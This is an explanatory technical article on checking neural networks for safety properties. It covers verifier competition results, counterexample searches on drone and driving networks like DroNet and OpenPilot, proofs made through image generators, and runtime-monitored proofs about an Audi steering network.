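Splitting the box makes the ranges narrower, but halving each of DroNet's 40,000 pixel ranges once produces 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, which is a number with more than 12,000 digits. The filter in the example still has a range of 1.25 in each of these boxes. Making them as narrow as the small box around a photograph would take six halvings per pixel, since 1/64 is almost exactly 4/255, and would produce 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

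Halving each of five inputs six times produces 2³⁰ boxes, about a billion. A verifier needs far fewer in practice, because it splits a box only when the bounds it computes don't settle whether the property holds there.

Having few inputs also limits which combinations of ReLU branches can occur. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches branches along a straight line across the square. Three hundred such lines divide the square into at most 45,151 pieces, each with one combination, so at most that many of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations can occur. With five inputs the maximum is about 20 billion, and with 300 or more, every combination may occur. The puzzle construction needs one input per variable, so it does not show that networks with two or five inputs are hard to check.

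The ACAS Xu aircraft networks are the standard example of the easier case. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When researchers first worked on these problems, some took seconds, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 92, so roughly half of the problems needed more than a quick search and one set of bounds.

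ACAS Xu properties cover only part of the possible encounters between aircraft, but verifiers can check a whole input domain when the network has few inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests safety certificates, which are networks meant to guarantee that a controlled machine stays safe, for tasks with two to six state variables. Each property must hold for every state in a bounded space. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, and the property held in half of them.

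Tools can check very large networks when few inputs vary or the changes are small. The TLL benchmark has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and its box lets both inputs range from −2 to 2. Five tools solved all 32 problems in 2025. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but those boxes allow only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. DroNet has far fewer parameters than either, but its global properties let 40,000 inputs vary over their full ranges at once.

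Wide boxes don't cause the same problem for falsifiers, which search for counterexamples, because a larger box contains every counterexample found in a smaller box inside it. In 2025, two tools found counterexamples for all six problems in a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs.

### The band is not a region that anyone can supply in advance

The images with a collision probability between 0.1 and 0.2 may not form a small box, so an engineer can't count on avoiding most of the difficulty by giving the verifier a smaller box. For example, let an output q be the sum of min(x, 1 − x) over all inputs, the same function as y2 in the puzzle network, and let the condition be 0.1 ≤ q ≤ 0.2.

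With two inputs, the condition selects four thin strips, one across each corner of the square. They are separate because any path from one corner to another must cross a point where some input equals 0.5, and q is at least 0.5 there. With ten inputs there are 1,024 separate pieces, although the network needs only 20 ReLUs. The smallest box that contains all the pieces is the entire input box, so giving that box to the verifier would not reduce the region it has to check.

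In an image network made of ReLUs, the value before the final sigmoid is linear in the pixels within any region where every ReLU stays on one branch, so the band there is a flat slab cut off at the region's edges. In the next region, the slab usually has a different tilt and position, or is missing. Listing all the pieces would mean going through the possible combinations of branches, which the verifier was supposed to avoid. Kotha and colleagues say that computing such a set exactly is intractable in general, so INVPROP only encloses it.

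An engineer can still pick an image known to lie in the band and check the property in a small box around it. A proof of this local property doesn't cover the rest of the band.

### Residual connections, pooling and smooth functions

DroNet's residual blocks give each value two routes to the next layer, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for both routes depending on the same value. For example, if y = x − ReLU(x) and x is between −1 and 1, the true range of y is −1 to 0, because y is zero for positive x and equals x otherwise. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives −2 to 1. Linear bound propagation combines the terms before computing numerical bounds, which are exact in this example.

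Whether a verifier can handle residual connections therefore depends largely on its software. The verifier nnenum gained some support for them only in 2026. That year, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on residual networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, about twelve times as many as DroNet has. Those problems concerned small changes to individual pictures.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, adds more cases. The larger of two values a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so finding the largest of nine values takes eight ReLUs. In a narrow box, one value often stays the largest throughout, and the verifier can copy it. But when every pixel ranges from 0 to 1, any of the nine may be the largest. Average pooling adds no cases because it is linear.

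Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder to handle than ReLUs. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but a smooth curve stays curved however often the verifier splits it, so the error shrinks without disappearing. DroNet's final sigmoid is harmless because a threshold on its output is equivalent to a threshold on its input, but this would not help with a sigmoid in the middle of a network. The competition's ViT benchmark uses transformers, whose inner layers contain a smooth function called softmax. These networks have at most 76,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as DroNet, and each pixel may change by only 1/255. The best tool in 2025 proved 125 of the 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove, so the success rate on unselected pictures would be higher.

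### Proofs about exact numbers, networks that round

Because many verifiers reason in exact real numbers while deployed networks round, the two can disagree about which inputs meet a condition. Suppose that a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

p = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

s = 20x

and that s must be at most 5 whenever p is at most 0.1. In exact arithmetic p equals x, so the condition holds only for x up to 0.1, where s is at most 2. The property is true. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so the addition loses x and p is always 0. The condition then holds for every input, and x = 1 is a counterexample with s = 20. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such numbers, but someone could plant them to get a faulty network certified.

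In most networks, rounding errors are tiny and matter only near a threshold, so a margin can account for them. Suppose a proof shows that steering stays within 9.99 degrees for probabilities from 0.0999 to 0.2001. If rounding never shifts the probability by more than 0.0001 or the angle by more than 0.01 degrees, then the running network stays within 10 degrees for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2. Someone still has to establish those error bounds for every image in the box.

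In 2025 the competition's organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. They scored the results twice, first strictly and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. For 2026 they ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

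Some tools have also certified false properties. In 2025, SoundnessBench contained 50 problems, all with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under the strict scoring, but their totals of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 and 18 under the tolerant scoring. The counterexamples therefore seem to have been extremely close to the boundary, and rounding may have contributed, although the benchmark's designers regard any such "proof" as a likely sign of a bug.

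In another case, with 200 problems on small images, the tool NNV reported 190 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19 problems. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict better than rounding does.

Verifiers can guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. To catch bugs, a verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) cut the size of such proofs by 37% to 82% and the time to check them by 30% to 88%, but slowed the verifier by 7% to 20%. The competition's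 organisers would like to require proofs eventually. The proofs would also have to account for rounding in the network itself.

### What current tools can decide

α,β-CROWN came first in the main track of the 2026 competition and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

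Many of these problems concern classifiers. The table lists the main benchmarks whose networks have continuous outputs, with the number of problems that the best tool solved in 2025.

| Benchmark | What the network computes | Inputs | Input box | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | A randomly generated function | 2 | −2 to 2 for both inputs | 32 of 32 |
| cersyve | Safety values for a controlled machine | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
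| LinearizeNN | Control of a taxiing aircraft | 4 | A region of positions and headings | 60 of 60 |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 5 | Small ranges | 21 of 21 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated drone | 6 | States in a ring-shaped region | 80 of 80 |
| NN4Sys | Predictions for databases and video streaming | 1–308 | Intervals of varying width | 194 of 194 |
| ml4acopf | Violations of power-grid limits | 22–402 | Changes around a known load | 63 of 69 |
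| Collins RUL | Remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 | In robustness tests, 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% | 62 of 62 |

The networks with the fewest inputs have the widest boxes. LinearizeNN and cGAN involve images, but each network begins with an image generator, so the verifier varies four or five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In the competition's image-recognition benchmarks, the box contains only images close to a known picture.

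The high success rates partly reflect how people choose the problems. A benchmark's time limits should normally total no more than six hours, which discourages problems that need days. The power-grid benchmark's designers also adjusted the size of the changes and the limits until a simple PGD search no longer found counterexamples.

Few of these benchmarks put a condition on a computed value. Collins RUL has "if-then" properties, but their conditions are ranges on the inputs. LSNC-ReLU comes closest to a band property, with the condition c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is the Lyapunov function and c1 and c2 are randomly chosen levels. Only α,β-CROWN had results for it in 2025, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. SAT ReLU has a condition on one output and a limit on the other, the same form as DroNet's rule, but its networks encode puzzles and have at most 100 inputs.

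## What did tests on drone and driving networks find?

In 2021 Shriver and colleagues ran four verifiers and six falsifiers on the ten DroNet band properties, with a limit of one hour per job. The verifiers (Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify) returned no answers because they did not support DroNet's residual blocks. Two of the falsifiers, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), found counterexamples to all ten properties.

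DroNet has over 475,000 neurons, roughly 1,600 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but these two attacks still worked on it. BIM follows the gradient much as PGD does, and its single attempt per problem was enough in every band, which suggests that gradient-based methods can find counterexamples easily. The other four falsifiers did much worse.

The result for the lowest band holds despite the mismatch of units in the team's property file. The mismatch made that band's limit looser than intended, and any angle that breaks the looser limit also breaks the intended one.

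### Steering limits around single photographs

The same study tested two versions of DAVE, a network that steers a car, with 10,277 and 82,669 neurons. Each takes a colour picture made up of 30,000 numbers and returns a steering angle. The team applied 50 local properties to each network, making 100 problems. Each property limited the steering angle for small changes to one photograph, with no condition on a second output.

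The verifiers found violations in 33 of the 100 problems. The falsifiers found violations in 82, including those 33. Neurify was the only verifier to find any. It found all 33 on the smaller network, where it ran out of time on the other 17 properties, and it ran out of memory on the larger network. No verifier proved any of the properties, so 18 problems remained undecided.

The median time for a successful attack rose only slightly, from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 on the larger. DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, found 44 violations on the smaller network and none on the larger. TensorFuzz, which mutates inputs randomly, was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found no violations on DAVE, which has 30,000. Because the falsifiers' results varied so much between networks, Shriver and colleagues recommend running several in parallel and stopping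 when one succeeds.

### Proofs about a smaller copy

If a network is too large for a verifier, an engineer can try to replace it with a smaller one. In a 2019 study, Shriver and colleagues built a tool for this called R4V ("refactoring for verification"). It removes layers, removes the shortcut connections from residual blocks, or shrinks the input image. It then trains the smaller network to reproduce the original's outputs, a process called distillation.

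They tested it on the twenty local DroNet properties and on ten steering properties for the larger DAVE network. Each check could run for up to 24 hours.

| Network checked | Verifier | Reported true | Reported false | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DroNet | Planet | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| DroNet cut to one residual block, without its shortcut | ERAN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| DroNet cut to one residual block, with a 10 by 10 pixel input | Planet | 1 | 2 | 17 |
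| Original DAVE | Neurify | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DAVE without two of its last layers | Neurify | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Planet could read the original DroNet here because the team had written a translator that handled residual blocks. It still decided none of the twenty properties in a day each, so better software support alone would probably not have rescued it in the one-hour test of 2021. (For Planet's run on the smaller copy, the paper's text gives three answers out of ten, but the counts in its table add up to twenty.)

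The twelve "false" results from ERAN may not be real violations of the property. ERAN computes an interval guaranteed to contain the output. The team modified it to return this interval and checked whether the interval lay within the property's limits. An interval that extends past a limit may simply be too wide, so "unknown" would be a safer label without a counterexample.

A proof about the copy also doesn't apply to the original. The copy of DroNet that ERAN checked had a mean squared steering error of 0.020, or a typical error of 0.14. If an output of 1 means 90 degrees, that is about 13 degrees, more than the 10-degree limit in the steering properties, so the copy and the original could easily differ on whether a property holds. R4V is useful if the engineer deploys the smaller copy, as R4V's developers propose.

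For DAVE, dropping two layers, which removed only about 1.5% of the neurons, was enough for Neurify to prove all ten properties. Each proof took just under three hours. The smaller network's mean squared error relative to the original was 0.003.

### Does a picture of static count?

The DroNet counterexamples from 2021 are limited as evidence about flying. When Toledo and colleagues repeated the search with PGD, it returned images that looked like random noise, unlike any street or any of DroNet's training images.

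Toledo and colleagues argue that such results are false alarms. A network learns to approximate a function from examples, which cover a tiny part of the input box. They say the network's behaviour should count as undefined for pictures unlike any of those examples, and that engineers waste effort when they try to fix faults found on images of static.

The property covers every picture in the input box, including pictures of pure static. If even one picture violates it, the property can't be proved for that network.

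Both points are right. The counterexamples show that the properties do not hold over the whole input box, but they are poor evidence about how often, or whether, DroNet would break the same limits in a street. To find out, someone has to define a smaller set of images for a falsifier to search.

### Searching only the images that a generator can produce

Toledo and colleagues define the set with an input distribution model, a generative network trained on the same kind of images as DroNet. They call the method distribution-based falsification and verification, or DFV. They used two kinds of generative network:

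- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. Training makes the lists resemble random draws from a bell curve, so that feeding new random lists to the decoder produces new images.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns by fooling the discriminator.

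After training, DFV keeps only the decoder or the generator. Call it M, and call its list of input numbers z, the latent vector. DFV places M in front of DroNet, so that M's output becomes DroNet's input. The property then becomes

for every z in Z: C(N(M(z))) → L(N(M(z)))

where C and L are the same condition and limit as before. Z is a box in which each latent number ranges from −c to c. For DroNet, z has 512 numbers, while an image has 40,000 pixels. The falsifier changes z instead of the pixels, and every counterexample it finds is an image that M can produce. No existing tool has to change, because M and DroNet together form an ordinary network with a box of inputs.

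The choice of c needs care when z is long. Toledo and colleagues state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent number. For 512 independent numbers, the box contains about 99.97% of random draws at c = 5, but would contain only about 25% at c = 3, the value they used in their main test on a clothing classifier.

A latent box also contains lists that random draws practically never produce. With 512 numbers, a typical draw lies about 23 units from the centre, while a corner of the box with c = 3 lies about 68 units away. The decoder's training included almost no lists near the corners. PGD moves every number by a fixed amount at each step, which tends to push the list towards a corner, so a search can stay inside the box and still return a strange image.

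### Fewer violations, closer to the training images

Toledo and colleagues ran PGD five times on each of the ten DroNet properties, with a limit of one hour per run. They did this once without a generative model, once with a VAE and once with a GAN.

| Images searched | Runs that found a violation | Properties broken | Similarity score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input box | 50 of 50 | 10 | At most 0.11 | 321 s |
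| Images from the VAE | 28 of 50 | 6 | At least 0.42 | 146 s |
| Images from the GAN | 9 of 50 | 2 | At least 0.42 | 259 s |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. With the VAE, PGD found violations in 28 of the 30 runs on six properties and in none of the 20 runs on the other four. With the GAN, it found violations in 9 of the 10 runs on two properties and in none of the 40 runs on the rest. Unlucky starting points are therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although PGD may have had the same difficulty in every run.

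The similarity score measures how well another, separately trained autoencoder can redraw an image. It should redraw familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. The encoder's output is partly random, so Toledo and colleagues redrew each counterexample 100 times and averaged the similarity. A score of 1 means the redrawn image is identical to the original.

The images found with either generator had features of the training images, such as roads, trees or a horizon. The VAE's images were blurry, while the GAN's had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features.

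The gap between 0.11 and 0.42 is large enough to show that DFV moved the search away from static. But the score is a doubtful measure of realism above that level. On the clothing pictures, counterexamples found with a VAE tended to score higher than real photographs from the test set. They can't have been more realistic than photographs, so the score must also be higher for images that are easy to redraw. Toledo and colleagues observe that the smallest latent spaces scored slightly higher because they produced less varied images.

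### What the generator leaves out

Toledo and colleagues suggest that when a search finds violations in the whole box but none with a generator, the violations are probably invalid. The DroNet results undermine this reasoning. The VAE led to violations of six properties and the GAN to violations of two, so for at least four properties the VAE produced a violation and the GAN did not. If a failed search with the GAN showed that violations of those properties were invalid, the road-like images that the VAE produced would count as invalid too.

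A GAN can miss images because of mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that GANs tend to produce sharper images than VAEs but cover less of the data.

In their tests on clothing pictures, the number of violations found depended on the generator, with the same classifier used throughout. They trained 90 VAEs of different shapes and ran PGD 1,500 times for each of six latent vector sizes. The number of violations for each size ranged from 866 to 1,306, and networks with more layers tended to yield fewer. They also varied c for one of the VAEs. PGD found violations in 25 of 100 runs at c = 0.25 and in 95 of 100 at c = 1.25.

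Even a perfect model of the training images would leave out situations missing from the training data. A later version of DroNet failed in a corridor with obstacles on alternate sides, a course unlike those in the car and bicycle recordings it was trained on. A generator trained on those recordings would probably never produce an image of that corridor, so a search through its images would probably miss the failure.

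A generator can also add images that don't belong, such as a sandal that Toledo and colleagues mention, which appears to be printed on a shirt. Even in a realistic violation, the drone may be flying correctly on a sharp bend, so a person still has to inspect it. DFV makes this inspection possible by looking for realistic images, because nobody can judge the right steering angle for an image of static.

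### The 25 disputed proofs

DFV can also, in principle, produce proofs, because a property that fails on images of static might still hold for every image a generator can produce. Toledo and colleagues report that this happened in the clothing experiment, where the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems once they placed a VAE in front of the classifier.

For nnenum with the VAE, the appendix instead lists 64 violations, 25 "unknown" results, 11 errors and no proofs. These total 100, from five runs on each of twenty properties. The 25 unknowns are almost certainly the same 25 cases as in the main text, and only one description can be right. The paper does not explain the difference, so these results are weak evidence that DFV has produced any proofs.

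If the proofs are real, they cover very little. To let all the verifiers run, the team used a decoder with two latent numbers and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. A proof would cover only the two-dimensional family of crude clothing pictures that this decoder can generate.

Verification needs a much better generator than falsification does. Falsification with a poor generator misses counterexamples or finds strange ones, but anyone can still run the original network on each counterexample it finds. Verification with a poor generator can produce a valid proof even though the network has a failure, and no one can detect that failure from the proof.

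### Small changes to recorded driving scenes

Another way to avoid static is to start from a recorded image and allow only small changes. *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification* (Von Stein and Elbaum, 2022) did this with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that supports more than 150 car models. OpenPilot's main network, supercombo, takes two consecutive camera images and three other inputs, including its own state from the previous step. It returns 6,472 numbers describing, among other things, the path ahead, the lane lines and the cars in front.

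The researchers wrote three local properties, each limiting how far a prediction could move when the falsifier changed the images slightly. They chose ten recorded scenes and ran PGD ten times on each, with up to 100 random restarts per run.

| Prediction | Largest permitted change | Runs with a counterexample | Scenes with a counterexample | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lane lines | 10% margin | 17% | 4 of 10 | 223 s |
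| Position of the nearest lane lines | A quarter of a lane, 0.925 m | 47% | 6 of 10 | 124 s |
| Confidence in the position of cars ahead | 10% margin | 58% | 6 of 10 | 197 s |

Nine of the ten scenes had a counterexample to at least one property. In one counterexample, the far end of the network's predicted right-hand lane line moved 1.118 metres to the right and that of the left-hand line moved 0.302 metres to the right, producing a slight right-hand bend that was not in the original picture. The altered picture was grainy, but a person could still read the scene easily.

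The objection about static does not apply to these counterexamples, but they may be unlikely to occur in practice. When von Stein and Elbaum added random noise of the same overall size to the ten scenes, the predictions barely changed. A violation required changes that PGD had chosen for this network. An attacker might produce such changes, but ordinary camera noise probably would not.

The test also covered only the network's output. Von Stein and Elbaum kept the other three inputs fixed, although in a moving car the network's state changes from one step to the next. They did not test whether the car would follow the false bend or whether the next few images would correct the error.

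The study shows that the falsification method used on DroNet can work on a network in everyday use. Adapting the software took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, mostly tests. The main additions were support for several inputs and an operation that splits data into parts. None of the three properties had a condition on another output, but the converted form would allow one.

A falsifier can also vary the scene instead of the pixels. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. They described runway scenarios in a programming language called Scenic and used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail. Every counterexample is a scene that the simulator can render, so its realism depends on the simulator rather than on a trained generator.

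### Proofs through an image generator

Verification through generators has progressed furthest on networks that guide a taxiing aircraft. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, checked a network that looks at a runway through a camera on the wing. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Guy Katz who proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete.) The network reduces each picture to 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle:

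steering = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The team trained a GAN on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its generator takes the true position and heading, plus two latent numbers for other differences between pictures, such as which part of the dashed centreline is in view. With the generator in front of the controller, the verifier had to vary four numbers instead of 128 pixels.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over all the pictures the generator could produce there. They combined these bounds with a model of the aircraft's motion to find which cells it could reach next. This gave a guarantee about movement over time, which a limit on a single output cannot provide. An aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would come close to the centreline within 16 seconds and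 stay there.

The guarantee covers only generated pictures, and Katz and colleagues tried to measure how much that leaves out. For each training picture, they searched for the closest picture that the generator could produce. The search revealed a serious fault in one of their two candidate generators: it drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof with it would not have covered any view with a dash. Even close matches show only that the generator covers the training pictures, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

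They also narrowed the range of the latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because pictures generated from values near the ends of the original range had visible faults. This was reasonable and hardly changed their coverage measure, but such choices about the generator can change what a proof covers.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the error that builds up when a verifier repeats this analysis step by step. They joined the generator, the controller and the motion model into one network, then chained copies of it to cover two or three steps at once. On the taxiing problem, the region where the aircraft might end up shrank from 661 cells to 240.

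They also checked a car's emergency brake, whose controller takes an image of a stopped vehicle ahead and outputs a braking force. They divided the combinations of distance up to 60 metres and speed up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For a convolutional network that ran 20 times a second, simulations showed that 3,463 cells could lead to a crash. In some of these, the car may be too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time. Analysing one step at a time proved no cells safe. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 safe, and analysing three proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided.

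Running the controller less often made the proof easier. 7.4% of the cells remained undecided at ten decisions a second, and 3.5% at five. But braking became slightly worse, and simulations showed 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells than before, respectively. For a controller with transformer layers, 7.8% of the cells remained undecided.

These networks are much closer to DroNet than the small networks in most control benchmarks are. But the generator had only four latent numbers, each limited to ±0.01, so the pictures for any given distance probably varied very little. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is no established way to mathematically describe the range of images a system might meet.

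The verifier competition's cGAN benchmark, which the best tool solved completely in 2025, also places an image generator in front of the network.

### Has a verifier decided the DroNet properties since?

The counterexamples from 2021 already show that all ten band properties are false over the whole input box. A current verifier that begins with a PGD search might well find such counterexamples too, but no study published up to December 2026 appears to report a verifier's result on any of the ten, either for the whole box or for images from a generator.

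Residual blocks no longer explain this gap, since α,β-CROWN now solves most of the competition's problems on larger residual networks. Those problems concern small changes to single pictures, as do the twenty local DroNet properties from 2019. Planet could not decide any of the DroNet properties when given a day for each, but current tools may be able to.

With the VAE, PGD found no violation of four of the band properties in any of the 20 runs. These properties may hold for every image that the VAE can produce, or PGD may have missed the violations. Toledo and colleagues left verifiers out of the DroNet experiment because the verifiers could not handle networks and generators of that size. A verifier would have to bound DroNet and the decoder together while 512 latent numbers vary. In the braking study, even the three-step analysis varied only 14 numbers, which were the distance, the speed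 and four latent numbers for each of the three steps.

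## What if the condition is a fact about the scene?

The requirement "if the road bends strongly to the right, never steer far to the left" limits the steering output with a single inequality, but no engineer can write the condition about the bend as a formula over pixels. Anyone who had such a formula could detect bends without machine learning.

People can easily label pictures of bends, though, and in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues turned such labels into a condition that a verifier can use. They studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The network is a standby for a conventional system that first detects objects and lane markings.

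### Training a characterizer

The method has four steps:

1. People label a set of images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. The engineer picks a layer near the output of the driving network, runs each image through the network and records the values of the neurons in that layer.
3. The engineer trains a small network, the characterizer, to predict the label from those values. Training continues until it classifies every training image correctly.
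4. A verifier searches for a case in which the characterizer outputs "yes" and the driving network's output is far to the left.

If f(x) stands for the late-layer values of image x, h for the characterizer and g for the remaining layers of the driving network, the search is for

an x with h(f(x)) = yes and g(f(x)) far left

This has the same form as a negated band property.

The search answers the original question only if the characterizer is right about every image, including those outside its training set. Cheng and colleagues state this as an assumption. A verifier can't check it, because there is no formula for deciding whether an image shows a bend, and so nothing to compare the characterizer with.

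### Why a verifier can skip the early layers

The characterizer and the steering output both depend on the image only through the chosen late layer. The verifier can therefore search over that layer's values instead of over images. If no set of values produces both a "yes" from the characterizer and a far-left steering output, then no image does either, because every image produces some set of values.

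If the verifier skips the early layers, it may consider combinations of values that no image produces. These can cause false counterexamples but not false proofs. Verification is also easier, because the verifier has only a few layers to bound and no pixels to handle.

Suppose the chosen layer has just two neurons, a and b. The steering angle is s = 60a − 40b − 10 degrees, where positive angles are to the right, and the characterizer outputs "yes" when a is at least 0.6. "Far left" means below −10 degrees. Whether the proof succeeds depends on which values of a and b the verifier has to consider:

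| Values considered | Lowest angle with a "yes" | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Any numbers | No lower limit | No |
| a and b from 0 to 3, computed from the pixel ranges | −94° | No |
| a and b from 0 to 1, recorded from training images | −14° | No |
| The same, with b − a at most 0.2 | −6° | Yes |

The condition matters here. Without it, the smallest set would still allow a = 0 and b = 0.2, which gives −18 degrees.

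Only the sets "any numbers" and "0 to 3" are certain to contain the values of every possible image, and both are too large for a proof. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over all pixel values always produced counterexamples, which experts rejected because the images looked nothing like a road. The team therefore used the ranges that the neurons reached on the training images. When these were still too wide, they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, the step that makes the toy proof succeed.

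### The monitor that the proof depends on

The proof does not cover a new image that produces a value outside the recorded ranges. Cheng and colleagues therefore make the proof conditional on a runtime monitor, a program in the car that compares each frame's late-layer values with the ranges and warns if one falls outside. They argue that a car needs such a monitor anyway, since an unusual value may mean that the training data had gaps or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

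Tight ranges make the proof easier but the warnings more frequent. If an engineer records N images, the chance that a new image from the same source falls outside a given neuron's range is at most 2/(N + 1). With 10,000 images and 100 neurons, up to about 2% of new images could trigger a warning, or about one every two seconds at 30 frames a second. The true rate would be lower because neurons tend to leave their ranges on the same images. Recording the differences as well would add more ways to trigger a warning. Widening every range would reduce the warnings but give the verifier a larger set to cover.

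The car has to compute the late-layer values for every frame, so it could also run the characterizer and check the rule directly. But with the proof, the engineer knows before anyone drives the car that this check cannot fail while those values stay inside the ranges.

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) describes using late-layer values without a characterizer. Each training image gets a small box around its own late-layer values, instead of all the images sharing one large box. Training penalises the network if its output anywhere in an image's box could differ from that image's label by more than a tolerance. If the penalty reaches zero, any new image whose late-layer values fall in one of the boxes gets an output within the tolerance of the label for that box. For a network that locates the centre of the lane, the tolerance can be based on how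 much human labels vary. When people marked the centre twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, their two marks were often 10 pixels apart.

For bends, this would guarantee right-hand steering on any image whose values are close to those of a labelled right-hand bend, but not on bends whose values fall between the boxes.

### What Cheng and colleagues proved about the Audi network

The recorded ranges came from images of one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, taken in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues encoded the network's last layers and the characterizer as a mixed-integer problem. They proved that if the monitor raises no warning, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

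The researchers could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight on a right-hand bend. They suspect the main reason is a limitation of the network itself, which would mean it does suggest steering straight on some right-hand bends.

At least two other explanations are possible. The late-layer values that break the rule may be a combination that no image produces. Or the characterizer may output "yes" for a road that is almost straight, where steering straight is correct. Roads range gradually from straight to strongly bent, so some images will always lie close to the characterizer's threshold. The rule about steering far left leaves a wide margin for both kinds of error, while the rule about steering straight leaves almost none. Nobody can judge the road from late-layer values alone, so someone would have to find an image that produces them to tell whether the counterexample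 is a real error.

### Why the characterizer could not detect traffic in the next lane

Cheng and colleagues also tried to train characterizers for other conditions. The one for vehicles in adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance.

Cheng and colleagues explain this using the information bottleneck, a theory of how networks learn. A network that turns a large image into a few numbers tends to discard whatever those numbers don't depend on. If the next waypoint is the same with or without a lorry in the next lane, the late layers tend to lose any trace of the lorry. A verifier then cannot prove anything under the condition that a lorry is there, although they note that engineers could still look for counterexamples by collecting more images or using adversarial attacks.

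Later measurements on other driving networks support this explanation. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues trained a network to predict speed and steering angle from images in a driving simulator. The last layer before the output had hundreds of neurons, but during training its values settled close to a plane, with one dimension for each output. This happened only with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, though a very small penalty was enough. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), Rangamani and Unal found the same pattern in several layers below the last one, including in a network that predicts speed and steering.

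These measurements show that little variation remains outside the plane. What remains might still contain a weak signal about the lorry, which a characterizer might be able to amplify. Also, neither team studied the Audi network.

The collapse also casts doubt on the successful proof. If the late layers encode little more than the outputs, a characterizer for right-hand bends can detect little except that the network is about to steer right. "If the characterizer outputs 'yes', the network does not steer far left" then becomes close to "if the network steers right, it does not steer left". If the network treated a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, it would steer left, the characterizer would output "no", and the rule would not apply. An engineer could test for this by running the characterizer on images of bends where the network steers badly.

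Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer would help with both problems, since earlier layers retain more information about the scene. But the verifier would then have to analyse more layers, and probably more neurons with recorded ranges.

### What a 98% guarantee leaves uncovered

Real characterizers make mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues also consider what a proof is worth without the assumption of perfection. They sort images into four groups, according to whether the road bends and what the characterizer outputs. Suppose that 20% of images show a strong right-hand bend, that the characterizer misses a tenth of these, and that it wrongly outputs "yes" for 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 images, that gives:

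| Characterizer's output | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 180 | 40 |
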